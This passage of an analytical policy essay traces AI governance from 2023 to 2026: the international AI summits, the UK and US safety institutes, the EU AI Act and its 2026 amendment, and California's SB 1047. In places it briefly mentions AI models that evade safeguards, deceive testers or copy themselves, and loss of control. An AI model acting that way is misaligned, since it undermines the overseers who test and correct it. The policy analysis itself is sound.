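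On 30 October, before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, organised the letter with two digital-rights groups. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute. They complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the agenda to include harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and the growing power of a few technology companies.

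The letter combines the distraction argument with the charge of regulatory capture, but its signatories did not dismiss future risks. They argued that dealing with present harms would help in managing later ones. That is plausible for audits and liability, which an agency could first try on hiring software. It is less plausible for biological weapons, since an agency would not learn from hiring software whether a model can help somebody culture a virus.

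In Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology*, Damini Satija noted that a week earlier Sunak had praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters, without mentioning research that found such systems discriminatory. The government hosting the summit may itself have been responsible for this kind of discrimination.

The complaint that critics were shut out was fair on behalf of workers but overstated on behalf of researchers who study present harms. The official guest list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under academia and civil society and 40 under industry. Half of those from industry have headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The academia and civil society entries include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute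 and Open Philanthropy, but also the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and AI Now, which had signed the protest letter. Most of the other 41 are universities and research institutes, and the full guest list includes no trade union.

Civil society had less representation in the most important discussions. The AI Now Institute said its executive director, Amba Kak, was one of three civil-society representatives "at the summit table", which probably means the leaders' session on the second day. She praised the promise of testing before release, but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

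### Harris's use of "existential"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, sided with the critics in a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity. Then she described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was not existential for the person or the family. She also suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy.

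None of the first three would count under Bostrom's definition, which requires a danger to all of humanity. Harris was using the word's emotional force to argue that "AI safety" should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to the species down to threats to individuals. This is a good argument against ignoring present harms, but it doesn't help a government decide which risk should get money and staff first, which was what the two sides were competing for. Her account of the larger threats was also narrower than that of existential-risk advocates. Both of her examples involve human attackers, and she did not mention a system that escapes its makers' control.

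Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models, and said the government was preparing rules for its own use of AI. She also announced $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. At Bletchley, Sunak's government launched its own AI Safety Institute, with a remit that ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. On paper, then, both institutes started with roughly Harris's wide definition.

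### Seoul and the company commitments

In Seoul, the governments made "innovation" and "inclusivity" goals equal to safety, but the Seoul texts still contain the most specific description of loss of control of any summit in the series. The ministers' statement, reproduced with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) on an Australian government site, lists among severe risks models that evade safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

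Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework had to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable". The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below those thresholds.

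This was a sort of conditional pause, and it went further than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, in which nobody had promised to stop anything. Its weakness was that each company set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards. The promises also faced the problem of competition that Max Tegmark had raised in 2023, because the first company to cross one of its thresholds would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

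The guest list also changed. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 participants from industry and only nine from academia and civil society. The Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, remained on the list, but AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League did not. China took part but signed neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text.

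### Paris and the two refusals

By February 2025 Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model that cut Nvidia's share price by 17%, as DW reported. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the third summit with Narendra Modi of India, hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry, but he still told delegates that AI needed rules to move forward.

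Vice-President J.D. Vance went much further in the other direction, telling the delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already on top. The second warning matched Marc Andreessen's version of the regulatory-capture argument. Vance said AI would never replace human beings and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He made one exception, for preventing predators from reaching children online, which he contrasted with policing misinformation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of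 European-style precaution.

The joint text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has one short paragraph about safety. In it, the signatories commended the earlier summits and "noted" the company commitments. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to reliable information. The text contains nothing about the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul or the tougher proposals left over from Bletchley.

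Civil-society groups gained more from the Paris text than existential-risk advocates did. Governments endorsed avoiding market concentration, studying AI's effects on jobs and measuring its energy use, and mentioned human rights, gender equality and consumer protection. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the European consumer organisation BEUC were among the signatories. However, the commitments were mostly aims and observatories, and they gave nobody an enforceable right.

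Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, for reasons the Law Gazette described as "apparently" contrary. The US gave no reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that Washington found the text too friendly to regulation. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Trump. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see exactly what the British government disagreed with. The head of the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

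### What "security" kept and dropped

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", which is difficult to reconcile with its statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the broad remit of 2023 had never described the institute very well, and the renaming mainly brought the official remit into line with what the staff were already doing.

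Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee. Other parts of the department would handle bias, for example through a competition to fund technical remedies for discrimination. The institute would test how much models could help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle also kept loss of control as part of the institute's work, though he didn't use the phrase. He cited Bengio's report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them.

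The harms Kyle kept within the institute's work differ from those he moved elsewhere more in who causes them than in when they occur. The institute kept harms caused by criminals, hostile states and perhaps the models. Some of these are present harms, since the new criminal-misuse team was to work on fraud and on sexual abuse images of children. The institute lost responsibility for harms that an employer, a lender or the government itself causes by using a biased system in the ordinary course of business, such as Satija's example of benefit-fraud software.

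In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

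Lutnick mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control in his statement. The word "demonstrable" could make loss of control harder to study, because the people who worry about it are most concerned with behaviour that nobody can demonstrate until a model is capable enough to be dangerous. But an evaluator who caught a model deceiving its testers could reasonably call that a demonstration, so the word's effect depends largely on how CAISI's staff interpret it.

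Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both were partly right, because the institute kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but Lutnick expected the people running them to promote American industry as well.

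### New Delhi

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South and by far the largest. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) reported more than 500,000 visitors, over 3,000 times as many as at Bletchley. The organisers changed the theme from "action" to "impact". Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the accompanying boost in investment at $200 billion.

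The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "rights". It comes closest in a passage on "secure and trusted AI", where governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also took note of several voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI and a network of scientific institutions. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes separate voluntary commitments by AI companies about sharing data on how people use AI and evidence of its effects on jobs.

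The text left out nearly everything each side had asked for in 2023. It did not mention dismissal by algorithm, biased lending or surveillance, which the unions and rights groups had raised in their letter to Sunak, and it promised no seat for the people affected. It also omitted the thresholds and pre-release tests that existential-risk advocates wanted, and made no reference to losing control. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described New Delhi as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits, but governments had also dropped hazards with known victims.

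Access was a real demand, however, and not just a way to avoid discussing risk. Countries with few data centres, little research money and languages that chatbots handle badly may see being left out of the technology as the most pressing AI harm. Participants at Bletchley had raised the same concern, but the hosts there had given it much less attention.

The US and Britain, which had both refused to sign the Paris text, signed the New Delhi one. The US signature is fairly easy to explain, because the new text respected "national sovereignty" and had nothing on market concentration or consumer protection. Britain's is harder to explain. Its government had rejected the Paris statement because it had too little on national security and global governance, and a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated those reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords as late as July 2025. The New Delhi text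 is no more demanding on either subject, which makes it harder to believe that Britain's decision in Paris had nothing to do with the US decision.

### Did competition displace safety?

One explanation of the shift is that governments never accepted either account of AI risk, and signed statements of concern in 2023 because the statements required nothing of them. The Paris text supports this, since it contains neither the stronger proposals from Bletchley nor the thresholds from Seoul. The timing does too. At Bletchley governments had looked forward to more "AI Safety Summits", but by May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released its model, the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next one the "AI Action Summit".

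The rival explanation is that governments took the risks seriously until economic competition took priority. Vance's speech is the best evidence for it, along with Macron's search for investors and Lutnick's order to fight foreign regulation. Kyle, too, presented the renamed institute as a way to speed up AI adoption by building public confidence, and he announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

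Neither explanation accounts for why Britain and the US kept their institutes. A government that had never believed in catastrophic misuse would have had little reason to keep paying scientists to test for it, and one that cared only about winning a race could have shut the institutes down. Both governments instead moved the concern from summit declarations to the institutes, which work closely with the national-security services and where testing for misuse was compatible with rivalry with China. Concern about discrimination had no similar institutional support. In the US, the agencies that might have taken it up were withdrawing their advice on the subject at about the same time.

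The shift also happened partly because hosts set the agenda. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, Macron wanted investment, and Modi wanted wider access. The number of signatories also tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all accept is unlikely to be strict.

Competition probably best explains why the US turned so sharply in 2025. The turn was easy because the summit promises were voluntary, so no government had to repeal anything to abandon them. The EU had put its AI rules into legislation and could not change course as easily.

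## The European Union's AI Act

Work on the EU's AI Act began well before ChatGPT. Krištofík recounts that Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019 to tackle AI regulation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then spent three years amending it, and added a compute threshold to what had been a law about how people use AI.

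### The 2021 draft and the trouble with ChatGPT

The Commission sorted AI systems by use. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. The main duties applied to "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to assess its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure a person could oversee it. Makers of chatbots would only have to tell users they were talking to a machine.

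This scheme depends on a system's intended purpose, which the company selling it defines. That works for a program that ranks job applicants, but ChatGPT has no particular purpose, and the 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. If an employer used such a model to rank applicants, the duties would probably fall on the employer or on a small firm that had adapted the model, and neither could inspect the training data or repair the model. Senator Mazie Hirono raised a similar problem in Washington in May 2023.

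National governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. In their joint position of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for separate duties on "foundation models", its term for large models that other companies build on.

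People outside the EU's institutions were also divided before ChatGPT. The political scientist Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the 2021 draft. According to a summary by Oldenburg and Papyshev, he found that respondents disagreed about what AI is, how it relates to society, how far law should steer technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific debates. Different kinds of respondents described the problem differently, and respondents also disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules. The study is good evidence that the disagreement was about more than chatbots, but weaker evidence of who influenced the law, since companies can also lobby officials in private.

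### What each side wanted in 2023

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had met European Commission officials in 2022 and sent them a paper on the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Legislators later dropped wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed. In May 2023, about a week after asking US senators for a licensing scheme, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

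The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose models. It thought the duties should fall on whoever can fix a defect, usually the developer. Otherwise, a small European company that built a product on an American model would be held responsible for flaws it could not see.

Some of the institute's strongest critics asked legislators for much the same thing, to cover developers of general-purpose models, though for different reasons. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and other researchers published a brief against exempting these models. They wrote that the models had already caused wide-ranging harm, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Two weeks earlier, Gebru had accused the pause letter's signatories of fearmongering.

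Civil-society groups cared at least as much about the state's use of AI. In July 2023, 150 organisations asked the negotiators to ban facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, and several uses of AI against migrants. They also wanted organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people harmed by such systems to have a way to complain. They opposed a clause that would let companies decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk field was not high-risk.

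In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly ended the attempt to regulate foundation models. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. France and Germany also had their own model developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

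The three governments argued much as OpenAI had about GPT-3. Developers of general-purpose models have an obvious reason to prefer use-based rules, because these mostly bind their customers. Civil-society groups also wanted use-based rules, but in addition to duties on developers.

### Two kinds of rule in one law

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The negotiators kept the Commission's list of high-risk uses and added a chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

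According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the second group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold President Biden had set for his reporting requirement six weeks before the deal. When the negotiators agreed on this threshold, outsiders thought only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had exceeded it.

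A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The developer can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

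The Act's explanation of systemic risk includes concerns from both sides of the debate. It does not mention extinction, but it lists help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions. It also lists harmful bias, disinformation and damage to democratic processes.

Civil-society groups got part of what they wanted on surveillance. The Act bans building facial-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions. Police may still use live facial recognition in public for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies also got the clause that lets them classify their own systems as not high-risk. But the European Commission says that software that ranks candidates for a public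 employment agency, for example, does not qualify, because its rankings directly affect which candidates employers see.

### Working out which rule applies

Engineers estimate the operations used in training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

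Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. Now take an imaginary hiring tool with 100 million parameters that a small company has trained on 10 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements:

6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18

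The hiring tool would need about 1.7 million times as much training compute to reach the threshold. The Act still classifies it as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses.

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the Chinese start-up built its reasoning system, R1, is harder to assess. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so the smaller figure belongs in the formula.

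| System | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Systemic-risk presumption | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Only if somebody puts it to a high-risk use |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No, but the Commission can designate it | Only if somebody puts it to a high-risk use |
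| Imaginary hiring tool | 100 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10^18 | No | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of its time but used a third of the operations that trigger the presumption. The opposite problem is that more models exceed the threshold every year as computing gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it by June 2025. Legislators expected this and, in a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, told the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

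If a software company builds a hiring product on Llama, Meta has to test the model for systemic risks, and the software company has to meet the high-risk duties for the product. This answers Senator Hirono's question better than Altman or IBM did, because nobody has to decide what a general-purpose model is for until somebody sells or uses it for a particular purpose.

### The Code of Practice and the list of risks

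The Act does not specify how a developer should assess systemic risk. The Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a voluntary code of practice on the subject, and published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Developers who sign promise to write a safety framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and release a model only if the remaining risk meets that standard. Companies had made similar promises in Seoul in 2024, but the code is based on legal duties, and the AI Office can fine a developer who neglects them.

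The hardest dispute was over which risks every signatory had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among them. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that narrowing a law through a code was "dangerous" and "undemocratic". They said risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that developers had to assess.

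The experts had a reasonable legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a large model. But the definition also refers to harm that can spread at scale. If thousands of employers build on the same model, its biases will affect more people than those of any single recruiter.

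The final code is a compromise that gives priority to catastrophic risks. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they identify. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

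*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the code with the Act and with ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. The group treated social and environmental well-being as central and wanted the public involved. In the code, trust depends mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, such as model reports and test results. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that large technology companies now help write the rules they are supposed to obey, and that this risks regulatory capture.

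Some critics of the code are right about how much it lets developers decide for themselves, and about its neglect of labour and the environment. They go too far in claiming that the Act itself never acknowledges AI's material consequences, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. Signing the code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, and in 2026 the EU's legislators described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

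### AlgorithmWatch on long-term risk

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that had campaigned for stronger rights in the Act, set out its position on existential risk two months after the code appeared. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but they object to how longtermists reason about these risks, for three reasons.

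Putting extinction first in AI policy creates three problems. The first is determinism. Policymakers who assume that superintelligence is coming ask how to make it safe and forget to ask whether anybody should build it. The second is false precision. A longtermist's probability of extinction is an opinion, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by repeated trials. The third is an illusion of neutrality. The longtermist calculation leaves out dignity and justice because they are difficult to count, but it seems uncontroversial because everybody opposes extinction.

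Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism suits AI companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about them if it does not. They suggest that concern for the distant future should lead people to protect human rights now, because a society that loses its democratic institutions may be unable to cope with a later catastrophe.

This last point is their best, and existential-risk advocates could accept all of it. The criticism of the arithmetic and the comparison with Pascal's wager have little force against someone who expects a catastrophe in their lifetime. Personal estimates of probability are also unavoidable for events that have never happened, and refusing to estimate a risk does not make it zero.

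The argument about profits leaves out that existential-risk advocates ask for a halt to training, which would cost a frontier company far more than an audit for bias. Loi and colleagues also write that dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate, but in 2023 the Future of Life Institute and its critics both pressed the EU to regulate general-purpose models without agreeing on philosophy.

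### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had begun, the Commission proposed amending the Act. Parliament approved the resulting amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and they took effect on 27 July. They postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

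Officially, the changes were needed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The political motive was growth, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the changes as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, told entrepreneurs "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

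Civil-society groups wanted Parliament to reject the AI omnibus. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other groups, accepts that late guidance was a problem but argues that the answer was to write it. The analysis warns that companies have learned to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. It also notes that German pressure helped move machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into separate product-safety law, which the groups considered less suited to dealing with bias or the monitoring of workers.

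Their most serious objection is to the exemption for systems already on sale. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, if one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt too. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. This exemption was already in the 2024 Act, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. Public authorities that use older systems must make them comply by August 2030.

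The groups did block one Commission proposal, which would have let companies stop listing in a public register the systems they classify as not high-risk. Companies must still list these systems, but they no longer have to publish their reasons for the classification or the countries where they sell them. The register is also late. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that it would not open until the second half of 2027.

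### The ban on "nudification"

Legislators also used the amendment to add a ban covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Around the start of 2026, people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexually explicit images and about 20,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Eunews. Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

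The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, and all child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban by selling a system designed to make such material, or a general-purpose system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make the material.

This rule makes the developer of a general-purpose system responsible for one foreseeable misuse, whatever the system's size, so it differs from both a compute threshold and an ordinary use-based rule. The US Federal Trade Commission had taken the opposite position in the Rytr case, objecting to punishing potential misuse. The EU's legislators partly addressed that objection by accepting reasonable safeguards as a defence.

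The Grok case also shows a weakness in the Code of Practice. xAI had signed the safety chapter, but sexual abuse was not among the four risks that signatories must always assess. A developer could therefore have tested carefully for bioweapons risks and still have released an image generator that was used to abuse people on a huge scale.

Not all civil-society groups welcomed the ban without reservation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* called the harms "real and severe", but warned that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays elsewhere in the amendment. It pointed out that authorities could still use emotion recognition on migrants. The distraction argument usually concerns far-off catastrophes, but AlgorithmWatch applied it to a present harm. In June 2026, one national regulator said officials had not yet settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the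 AI Office, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

### Which frame lost more by the delay

The amendment set back the present-harms side much more than the existential-risk side. It postponed the duties meant to protect job applicants, borrowers, pupils and migrants. The systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office began enforcing the Act on schedule, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendment also widened the office's powers over products that developers build on their own models.

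The loss is limited because discrimination in hiring is still illegal in the EU and the Act's earlier bans still apply. For 16 months, rejected applicants lost the requirement that somebody check the software before it was used to assess them, along with records that could help them prove their case. Existential-risk advocates also had less to lose, because the duties that survived let developers set their own standard of acceptable risk and the EU never considered anything like a licence to train a model.

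The pressure to delay the high-risk rules came from industry, the German government and a Commission worried about growth. There is little sign that fear of extinction caused the delay. A likelier explanation is the number of companies affected. The systemic-risk rules bind perhaps one or two dozen developers, mostly American and Chinese, while the high-risk rules would apply to thousands of European businesses that can invest elsewhere and have governments to represent their interests. Germany, which had argued in 2023 that the EU should regulate applications of AI instead of models, was asking by 2026 for relief from the rules on applications.

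## State laws in California, New York and Colorado

The EU put rules about the size of AI models and rules about their use into a single law, while American states have mostly passed separate laws for each. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state with a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Three months later California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. The technology industry fought both, so what happened to them helps show whether rules against present harms meet less resistance than rules against catastrophes.

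### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill. Three outside groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement; Encode Justice, the youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, legislative staff quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement, and recommended the bill as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They also reproduced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes protection against discrimination, though nothing in the bill would have enforced that protection.

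The text that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is about disasters much smaller than extinction. It defines a "critical harm" as any of the following, if an AI model causes it or materially enables it:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that results in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
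- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The third item expresses the fear of losing control of AI in terms of criminal law. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The committee's staff estimated that the largest models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but only legislators could have changed the cost threshold.

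Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

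The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages.

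SB 1047 was weaker than the licensing scheme Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate, because it did not require permission to train a model, but stronger than President Biden's executive order, which only required reports.

The bill's weakest part concerned fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new data. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless somebody else had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune it. The committee's staff doubted that this was workable. They cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, perhaps 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. A company that let the public download its model could thus be responsible for dangerous changes that a stranger had made cheaply. Developers of open models therefore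 had a much better reason to object than those who kept their models private.

### "Hypothetical" risks and the replies

The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and, as Fortune reported, the Assembly by 41 to 9 in August. But San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it.

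Some technology executives called the bill's premise "science fiction". In an unusual step for a state bill, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and described its concerns as "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The concerns were hypothetical in that no AI model had caused mass casualties and the models the bill covered did not yet exist.

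Supporters thought that was the right time to legislate. The committee's staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that regulation will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harms. The staff added that the companies had acknowledged the risks themselves and claimed to carry out similar tests already, so the duties were "not onerous".

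Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, wrote *Guide to SB 1047* to correct what he saw as misreadings of the bill. The bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training. It required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, rather than proof that a model was safe.

An injured person can already sue a negligent company, but only after the injury, which does little to prevent a harm such as an epidemic. SB 1047's main addition would have been to let the attorney general act on an imminent threat. It would also have required companies to keep a written record of what they had tested.

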